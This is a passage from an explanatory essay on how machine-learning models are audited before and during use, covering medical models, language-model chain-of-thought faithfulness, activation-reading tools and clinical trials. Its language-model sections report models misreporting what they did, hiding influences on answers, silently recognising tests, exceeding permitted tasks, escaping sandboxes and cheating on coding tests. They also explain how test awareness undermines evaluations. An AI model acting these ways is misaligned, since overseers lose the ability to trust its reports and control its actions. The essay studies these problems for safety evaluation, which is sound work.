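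A developer can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so a reviewer should be wary of any supplied by someone who wants the model approved.

### From an explanation to a test

These results count against using an explanation as proof that a model is sound, but an explanation can still help people decide what to test, as the husky explanations did. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model by running it on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether small changes to ten pixels together affect the output, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The same formula gives five runs for a single feature.

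Suppose a heat map for a knee X-ray model highlights a hospital tag on images that the model has classified as arthritis. The reviewer takes 200 X-rays that have no tag and that the model classifies as healthy, and pastes the tag onto each. If 180 of the predictions change to arthritis, the model relies on the tag. The reviewer also tests a blank patch of the same size, since any unfamiliar object might change the predictions. If the blank patch changes six predictions and the tag changes seven, the heat map wrongly suggested that the model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used much the same test to establish which of their models were faulty before they computed any explanations.

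Suspicions can also come from staff, who may know that one clinic tags its images, or from the test data, where the conflicting cases may have an unusual number of errors. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a model's mistakes to search for shortcuts. If the model labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two pictures may share a feature unrelated to the bird. The method looks for such features inside the network and retrains the last layer to stop relying on them. Nobody has to name the shortcut first, but the method needs new images on which the model makes these mistakes.

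Once the test has confirmed a fault, the developers can collect more untagged arthritis cases or add tagged images of healthy knees to the training data. The reviewer then repeats the test on X-rays not used in the correction, and checks accuracy separately for tagged and untagged patients with and without arthritis. Each of these four groups needs enough cases to give a useful accuracy score. With two images in a group, as in Delzer and Bender's validation data, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found that such scores often led them to choose a poor correction. If the tag no longer changes any predictions but the model still misses arthritis in untagged patients, it may have learned another shortcut, which the reviewer then has to look for.

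## Examining a language model before release

Reviewers could repair the readable pneumonia model because it had a separate term for asthma. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 has no such term. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one by passing long lists of numbers through a neural network. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's publication on how these networks work, notes that a single neuron often represents many unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A reviewer who switched off neuron 1 to remove cats would remove chairs too. Researchers have tried to map such combinations, but different teams mapping the same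 model got different results.

A language model also has no single target to compare with a decision, because people will use it for thousands of tasks. Developers worry about its conduct in all of them, including whether it will lie about what it has done. Before release, they put the model in staged situations and watch what it does. They also read its written reasoning and, increasingly, inspect its internal activity. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

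### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself an output, so it may omit something the network used, even though it resembles the account an interpretable model provides. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Testers can check whether a model's stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a cue to the question and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a tester adds a note to 200 multiple-choice questions saying that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. The model gives that answer to 80 questions with the note and to 8 without it, so the note accounts for about 72 of the answers. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 18 of the 80 cases, it discloses the note's influence at most a quarter of the time.

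*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The result changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In their example the whole reply is "42", which leaves little room to mention the reward.

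Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran a larger test in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They planted biases in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and kept 163 versions that reliably showed one of three biases on medical questions. Training taught each version which answer to choose but not how to reason about it. The researchers then asked the models to think step by step, and another model judged whether the reasoning behind each biased answer openly used the patient's race, gender or age.

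A version counted as biased on race or age only if it gave the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with the relevant feature and at most 30% of matched cases without it, so at least half of its biased answers depended on the feature. For gender, the limits were 75% and 5%, so at least 93% of the biased answers depended on the feature.

| Planted bias | Versions | Biased answers that depended on the feature | Reasoning that admitted using it |
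|---|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | At least 50% | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosed in women | 59 | At least 93% | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | At least 50% | 9% |

A reviewer reading the reasoning would probably notice the race bias and miss the age bias. Changing only the patient's age would be a better test, but the reviewer would first have to suspect an age bias.

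These percentages describe a small model with artificial biases, so they may not hold for leading models. But the written reasoning of the newest models shows signs of becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

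### Turning internal activity into text

The lists of numbers inside a network as it processes text are called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates them into ordinary language, which they call a natural language autoencoder. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes an activation and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to know in advance what an activation means. The researchers score the result as follows:

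variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The tools in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions capture much but not all of the variation in the activations.

The two copies could have developed a private code, so a good score does not prove that a description is true. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

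The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and edited related words too. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense.

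The descriptions often contain false details. In the couplet example, one quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers established this by checking claims about the text. They had no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking, so they looked for other evidence before relying on those.

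### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the tool while deciding whether to release Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began using it, as if the user were really, say, a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

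In another case, the model had to use a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network contribute to an output, supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive.

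The audit also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. In one staged scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and did not mention in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

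To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions presented the situation as a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of responses, so the rates on tests need to be compared with the rate in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and 16% on a test of whether the model destroys files or does other damage while coding, although the model never mentioned its suspicion in the second test. The rate was under 1% in conversations with ordinary users.

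Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards those of a model that had been told it was being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 tests they tried. They use it to compare tests and warn that 26% is not an estimate of how often the model believes it is being tested. The measure can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than a check of the model's own statements did.

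### Why awareness of tests weakens the results

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would act the same way in real use. Suppose a model never deletes files without permission when it detects a test, but does so in 2% of other cases. If it detects 40% of the test scenarios, the measured rate will be 1.2%. If a later version detects 90%, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, even though it behaves no better in real use.

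As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data, the good results may depend on conditions that will be missing in use. The model may behave well because it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal whether it behaves differently in use.

A model can detect that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise, so detecting a test does not by itself invalidate the result. Developers can measure the effect of this detection by making scenarios more realistic, or by suppressing the activations associated with it, and then counting how often the model's actions change.

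### Testing auditors on planted faults

With a real model, nobody knows how many faults an audit has missed. Researchers therefore plant faults in a model and test whether an auditor can find them. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor, another language model, had to find the reason for these odd habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the audited model's activations, and in under 3% with other tools. When it could search the documents that had taught the model about the errors, it did well, and the descriptions added nothing.

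Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much broader test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour once with example conversations and once with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

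| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that fixed the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Replies produced after pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each used a second model to write a varied batch of prompts and gave the auditor all the replies. None of them looked inside the model being audited. When the auditor had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. The auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

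Tools that read or changed the activations helped only with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. They barely changed the rate on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the same weaker training. They lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

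Individual cases were more encouraging. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one of them, ordinary chat exposed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, pointed the auditor towards regulation and raised the count to 8, but batches of prompts that fixed the first words of the model's reply exposed it in 15. No internal tool helped with models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, whereas having the model write the user's messages exposed the pattern in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

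Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to reach the right answer even with useful evidence. When the auditor examined a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder correctly highlighted programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and never identified the cheating. Pushing activations towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these false confessions.

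These success rates are generous because they allow ten guesses. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a sound model.

Wang and colleagues audited their 163 medical models in a similar way. The auditor, an open model named Gemma 4 31B, first saw ten of the model's answers, three of which involved patients with the feature that triggered the bias. It could then write its own cases and ask for internal readouts. Another model scored its final description of the bias from 1 to 5. With questioning alone, the auditor did best on race, then gender, then age. The admission rates in the written reasoning followed the same order, and across individual models they had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's scores.

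All three internal tools improved the scores for race. One race-biased model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor used these words to identify underdosing, and its score for that model rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

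The age bias was the hardest to find, and steering towards honesty lowered the average score for it by 0.21. In one case, a steered reply invented a prescription for lithium, which led the auditor to pursue a theory about bipolar disorder and never test the patient's age. The score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. The internal tools therefore helped most with the bias that the models' reasoning already tended to reveal. The auditor may also have given up too early, since it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns with questioning alone.

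Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, so a developer cannot assume that an audit that finds 58% of planted faults would find 58% of natural ones. Wang and colleagues found that how hard a planted fault is to find depends partly on how planting it changes the rest of the model. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the bias in gender-biased models that kept more of their general chat ability.

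### What has changed release decisions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in the company's tests than the previous model had. In some tests the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

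A tester can observe both faults by comparing the model's actions with its instructions and its reports. OpenAI did not need to know their cause to stop the release, although knowing it would help in choosing the further training. Test awareness also matters less for a result like this one, because bad behavior is still a reason for concern even if the model recognized the test.

Anthropic's decisions have also depended heavily on behaviour. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because of greater uncertainty after the company disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released both models.

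In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again judged the risk low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its risk assessment also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers and interpretability research.

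The system card gives a figure for evaluation awareness, based partly on internal readouts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. But cheema complains that the card has little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model act better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the other results.

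Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5.1 in a test of whether models break out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

A rough calculation suggests that greater awareness would not explain the whole drop. Suppose the audit's awareness rates also applied to the sandbox test, and neither model ever escaped when it recognised a test. Mythos 5.1 would then have escaped in about 32% of the scenarios it did not recognise as tests. If Mythos 5.2 had escaped at the same rate when it did not recognise a test, it would have escaped in about 18% of all scenarios, far more than the observed 3.1%. The sandbox scenarios may have been easier to recognise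 than the audit's, though, so Anthropic would need to measure awareness in the sandbox test itself to settle this.

Tools that examine a model's internals have so far been more useful for explaining behaviour and judging how far to trust a test than for deciding on their own that a model is ready for release. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus more on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can invent details, and they take a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool writes about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

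### From the model to the system built on it

A hospital that builds an assistant on a language model adds its own instructions, patient records, software and staff. The developer's system card describes tests done without most of these, so the results may not apply to the finished system.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ even before a hospital adds anything to them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and some cybersecurity tasks, and Help Net Security reports that an older model, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Even a perfect account of the activations in Mythos 5.2 would not explain an answer that came from Opus 5.

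Instructions can also change how a model behaves. Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged calculator in a test whose instructions said that users could not see the tool's output. A hospital that connected the model to its laboratory system with different instructions might never see the fault, or might see it more often.

Other faults arise only in the finished system. Suppose a developer shows that, 98% of the time, a model correctly reports the laboratory result it receives. If the hospital's software supplies an out-of-date result in 5% of cases, the assistant will correctly report the current result only about 93% of the time (0.98 × 0.95). The hospital could find the software fault by comparing the assistant's answers with the original laboratory records, but the developer could not have found it by testing the model or reading its activations.

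## Whether reviewers notice faults in a model

The pneumonia team's doctors could explain the asthma rule once they saw it, but one success does not show how often reviewers find the faults in a model they can read. Researchers can measure this by planting faults and checking how often reviewers find them, as they can with language models.

Before deployment, reviewers audit the whole model and decide whether to release, repair or reject it. During use, a doctor sees one prediction for one patient and decides whether to follow it. The asthma fault would be much harder to catch during use, because the doctor would see only a predicted risk of 7.6%, which looks unremarkable. A reviewer reading the model's terms would see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. We may learn little about one of these tasks from an experiment on the other.

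### Auditing a whole model

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested doctors on a model that predicted deaths among intensive care patients. The model was a GA2M, the type Caruana's team had built. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then studied eight of the model's 68 terms. The researchers had picked four that fit medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors judged statements about the curves, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and typically felt certain they had understood.

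The doctors also decided whether each term should stay in the model, and they hardly agreed at all. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.01. If each doctor had sorted 80% of the terms correctly, with unrelated mistakes, it would have been about 0.36. The researchers think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the terms that matched what they knew.

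In an experiment by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020), data scientists missed most of the four faults that the researchers had built into the data. Eleven data scientists from a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model they could read, and five had Shapley values for a model made of boosted trees.

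| Fault in the data | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Weekly hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Federal employment listed under three different names | 1 |

Participants succeeded in 11 of 44 chances, even though the questions pointed them to the affected features and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. One participant noticed that an age of 38 raised the prediction more than any other age, could not say why, and decided it made sense. The group did better on a broader question, where 10 of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today.

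Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the explanations so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment. People with more experience gave lower ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. The survey also gives some support to interpretable models, because people read the additive model's charts more accurately than the Shapley charts.

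Newer studies have found similar problems. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 people recruited online saw an explanation of a discriminatory model, and some also saw accuracy statistics or other potentially persuasive material. The researchers concluded that the added material led to unjustified support for the model, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so they could not measure the effect precisely.

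### Language models as auditors

A language model can do some of the reading. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 described the pneumonia model's curves one at a time and looked for surprising patterns. This was a demonstration, and a later experiment used planted faults to measure how much such an auditor misses.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made three faulty copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without knowing which were faulty. It could run the models on any patients it invented but could not see inside them.

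GPT-6 Astra found the fault in 23 of the 24 faulty models on every attempt, and almost always listed it first. It missed the other fault, the smallest of the reversals, all three times. In that model, a symptom that should have raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 lowered them by the same amount. The asthma term in the earlier hospital example was about the same size, at −0.3.

The audits also produced many doubtful reports. A program could check 1,089 of the audits' reports against the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller than the researchers' threshold, while 15% of the checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. In 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted fault, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those the researchers could not find the first problem on its list. A hospital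 would therefore need to check every report, including the first on the list.

A short program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of fault found all 24. A language model would be more useful if it could find faults that nobody had thought to program for, but the experiment did not test this because the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds. The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, which barely improved its descriptions. They accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

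### Spotting one wrong output during use

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions from a linear regression, but only some people could see its coefficients. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

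The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The disadvantage disappeared in an experiment where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and it largely disappeared in another where a message on the screen pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers had already used the visible coefficients to work out which apartments the model would overprice, so the same information helped them find the fault in advance but made it harder for others to correct during use.

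Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from biased models. One of their models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital clinicians took part and that 73% of their diagnoses were correct without any model. A biased model without heat maps lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to The Hospitalist, although the researchers had thought the maps would make the fault obvious.

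This result is better evidence about how people use a model than about how they audit one. The clinicians were diagnosing patients, and each saw a model's output for only six cases. A reviewer who looked through hundreds of these heat maps to judge the model might well notice that they kept highlighting bone.

An explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), people deciding on referrals agreed with a wrong prediction 92% of the time when they saw which features had mattered most, compared with 77% when they saw no explanation. Each person saw only one wrong prediction, so the exact figures are uncertain.

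More recent evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control the bias, and they acknowledge that real models may give different results.

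Hiding a doubtful prediction is an alternative to explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Hiding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones overall, but the clinicians missed more cases of disease. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking at the patients' confirmed diagnoses, which a hospital would not yet have.

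### Organising a review

If people using a model often follow its mistakes, the audit has to find as many faults as possible before deployment. None of these experiments tested a complete audit procedure, but they suggest what one should include.

Reviewers should write down their expectations before they see the model. They can note whether each feature should raise or lower the risk, and by roughly how much, and list the patients who usually get special care. A doctor who has written that asthma raises risk will find it harder to explain away a curve that shows the opposite, the way the data scientist explained away the age of 38. The evidence for this step is indirect, because the people who benefited from making their own estimates first were pricing individual apartments.

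Some reviewers should be experts in the field who did not build the model. The developers chose the target and prepared the data, so they may hold the assumption that caused a fault. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners and found that companies distinguish a model's builders from its "breakers" and its users. The study did not measure whether people who did not build the model find more faults.

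Each reviewer should also judge every term independently and record a reason before the group discusses it. When reviewers agree as little as the twelve doctors did, a majority vote would hide how divided they are. If eleven doctors accept a term and one objects because she knows that her hospital sends those patients straight to intensive care, her reason should count for more than the vote.

### Measuring what the reviewers miss

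A hospital can test its reviewers by having someone else plant faults in a copy of the model. Other reviewers can examine an unaltered copy to show how often people report faults that are not there. No reviewer should see both copies, because comparing them would reveal the planted faults. The organiser should decide in advance what counts as finding a fault, as Liu and Yang did.

A reviewer may reject a faulty model for the wrong reason, so a test of reviewers has to score their reasons as well as their verdicts. *Tampered ML* (2026) did this with language models that had to choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. Even when a model chose correctly with the designs in one order but not in the other, its reasoning usually identified the flaw.

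Suppose a hospital plants 10 faults and its reviewers find 6. They also find 9 faults that nobody planted. The hospital can estimate how many real faults the model has:

estimated real faults = real faults found / share of real faults that reviewers find

The hospital doesn't know what share of the real faults its reviewers find, so it assumes the share is 60%, as it was for the planted faults. The reviewers found 9 real faults, which gives an estimated total of 9 / 0.6 = 15, of which they missed 6. The estimate changes a great deal if real faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones.

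| Share of real faults that reviewers find | Estimated real faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |

Even the 60% is a rough estimate, because reviewers who find anywhere from about 30% to 80% of such faults in the long run could plausibly find 6 out of 10.

Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones because they can be spread over several correlated features, as when part of the asthma pattern appears in the term for wheezing, while a planted fault often changes just one term. But real faults may be easier to find if they involve something every doctor knows. Kaur and colleagues altered the data before training, which probably produces more realistic faults than changing a finished model. Wang and colleagues found that their auditor did much better on racial bias than on age bias, so a hospital should plant several kinds of fault, including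 small ones, and report the results for each kind.

If the same reviewers find no real faults, the model may still have some. They would miss a single fault of average difficulty 40% of the time, and all of three unrelated ones about 6% of the time. A second review helps if the new reviewers notice different things. Running the same auditor again may not help, since GPT-6 Astra missed the same reversed symptom on all three attempts.

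## Trials in the place of use, and whether they can replace understanding

If reviewers have probably missed several faults, a hospital can still look for them by testing the model where it will be used. In the full sequence, researchers start with external validation, which tests the model on stored records from elsewhere. They then run a silent trial, using the model on current patients without showing staff its output. Finally, they run a randomised trial, assigning patients by chance to care with or without the model.

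### From stored records to live patients

External validation is the cheapest step and puts no patient at risk. It was enough to show that Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported. But it uses records already collected and cleaned, so it may not show whether the model works once connected to a hospital's own equipment.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that failed on live data. The network, at a Toronto children's hospital, used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data. From August to December 2020, the team ran it on new patients without showing the predictions to the patients' doctors. Its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged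 every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. But the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of images, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial. The first trial had shown only that the model failed, so the team had to find the cause by guessing and testing.

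Silent trials can also expose a mistake in choosing the development data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital records systems, gives the example of developers who exclude patients based on facts unknown at the time of prediction. For instance, they might leave out everyone who went home within a day. A hospital running the model at admission can't do the same, because it doesn't yet know who those patients are.

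A silent trial would probably have missed the asthma fault, because doctors would have gone on sending asthma patients to intensive care. The Toronto trial had a similar limit. It counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so it measured how well the model predicted the surgeons' decisions, not whether the operations were necessary. A hospital could learn more from a silent trial by listing the patients whom the model would have sent home but the doctors sent to intensive care, then asking the doctors why.

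A silent trial is safe because staff never see the model's predictions and so can't misuse them, but this also means the trial doesn't show how staff will respond to the model. Practice also varies, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found no formal guidelines for running these trials. The leader of the project behind the review would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting a model, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

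A randomised trial measures whether patients do better when staff use the model. Because the groups are formed at random, a large enough difference in outcomes is good evidence that the model caused it. Such a trial is harder to run than a trial of a pill because the model's effect depends on how people use it. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, point out that doctors may concentrate harder at first because they feel they are competing with a machine, and may later rely on it too much. A trial lasting a few weeks would measure only the first effect.

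Many early trials involved fewer than ten doctors. If the most experienced ones happened to get the model, their skill could explain the better results. Genin and Grote suggest randomising each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the model.

A trial can make an unfair comparison. In one colonoscopy trial, the researchers gave the control group a sham system that drew attention to bubbles and debris, so that doctors wouldn't know whether they had the real software. The real software was therefore compared with a distracting system, which is easier to outperform than ordinary practice.

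### What a run without failures can prove

Some mistakes are so serious that a hospital wants evidence that they almost never happen. Suppose a model has handled n cases without making such a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest plausible rate by setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

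n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n cases without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 cases without a failure support a rate below 1%, and about 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs in those 30,000 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 10,000.

Only cases in which the mistake could have happened count towards n. If the 30,000 patients include 300 pregnant women, a perfect record shows only that the failure rate among pregnant women is below 1%. In the second Toronto trial, the model caught all six obstructed kidneys among the girls, which Kwong and colleagues report as a sensitivity of 100%. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but solving the equation exactly gives an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate. A model that missed 39%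 of girls' obstructed kidneys would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. Even this limit assumes that the six cases were independent, and the trial often included several scans of the same child.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Above all, future cases have to resemble the ones in the trial. The Toronto team could have learned almost nothing about the first PNG image from thirty thousand correct answers on JPEG images. More cases of the same kind don't help, because someone has to work out which changes matter.

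### The case for judging a model by its results

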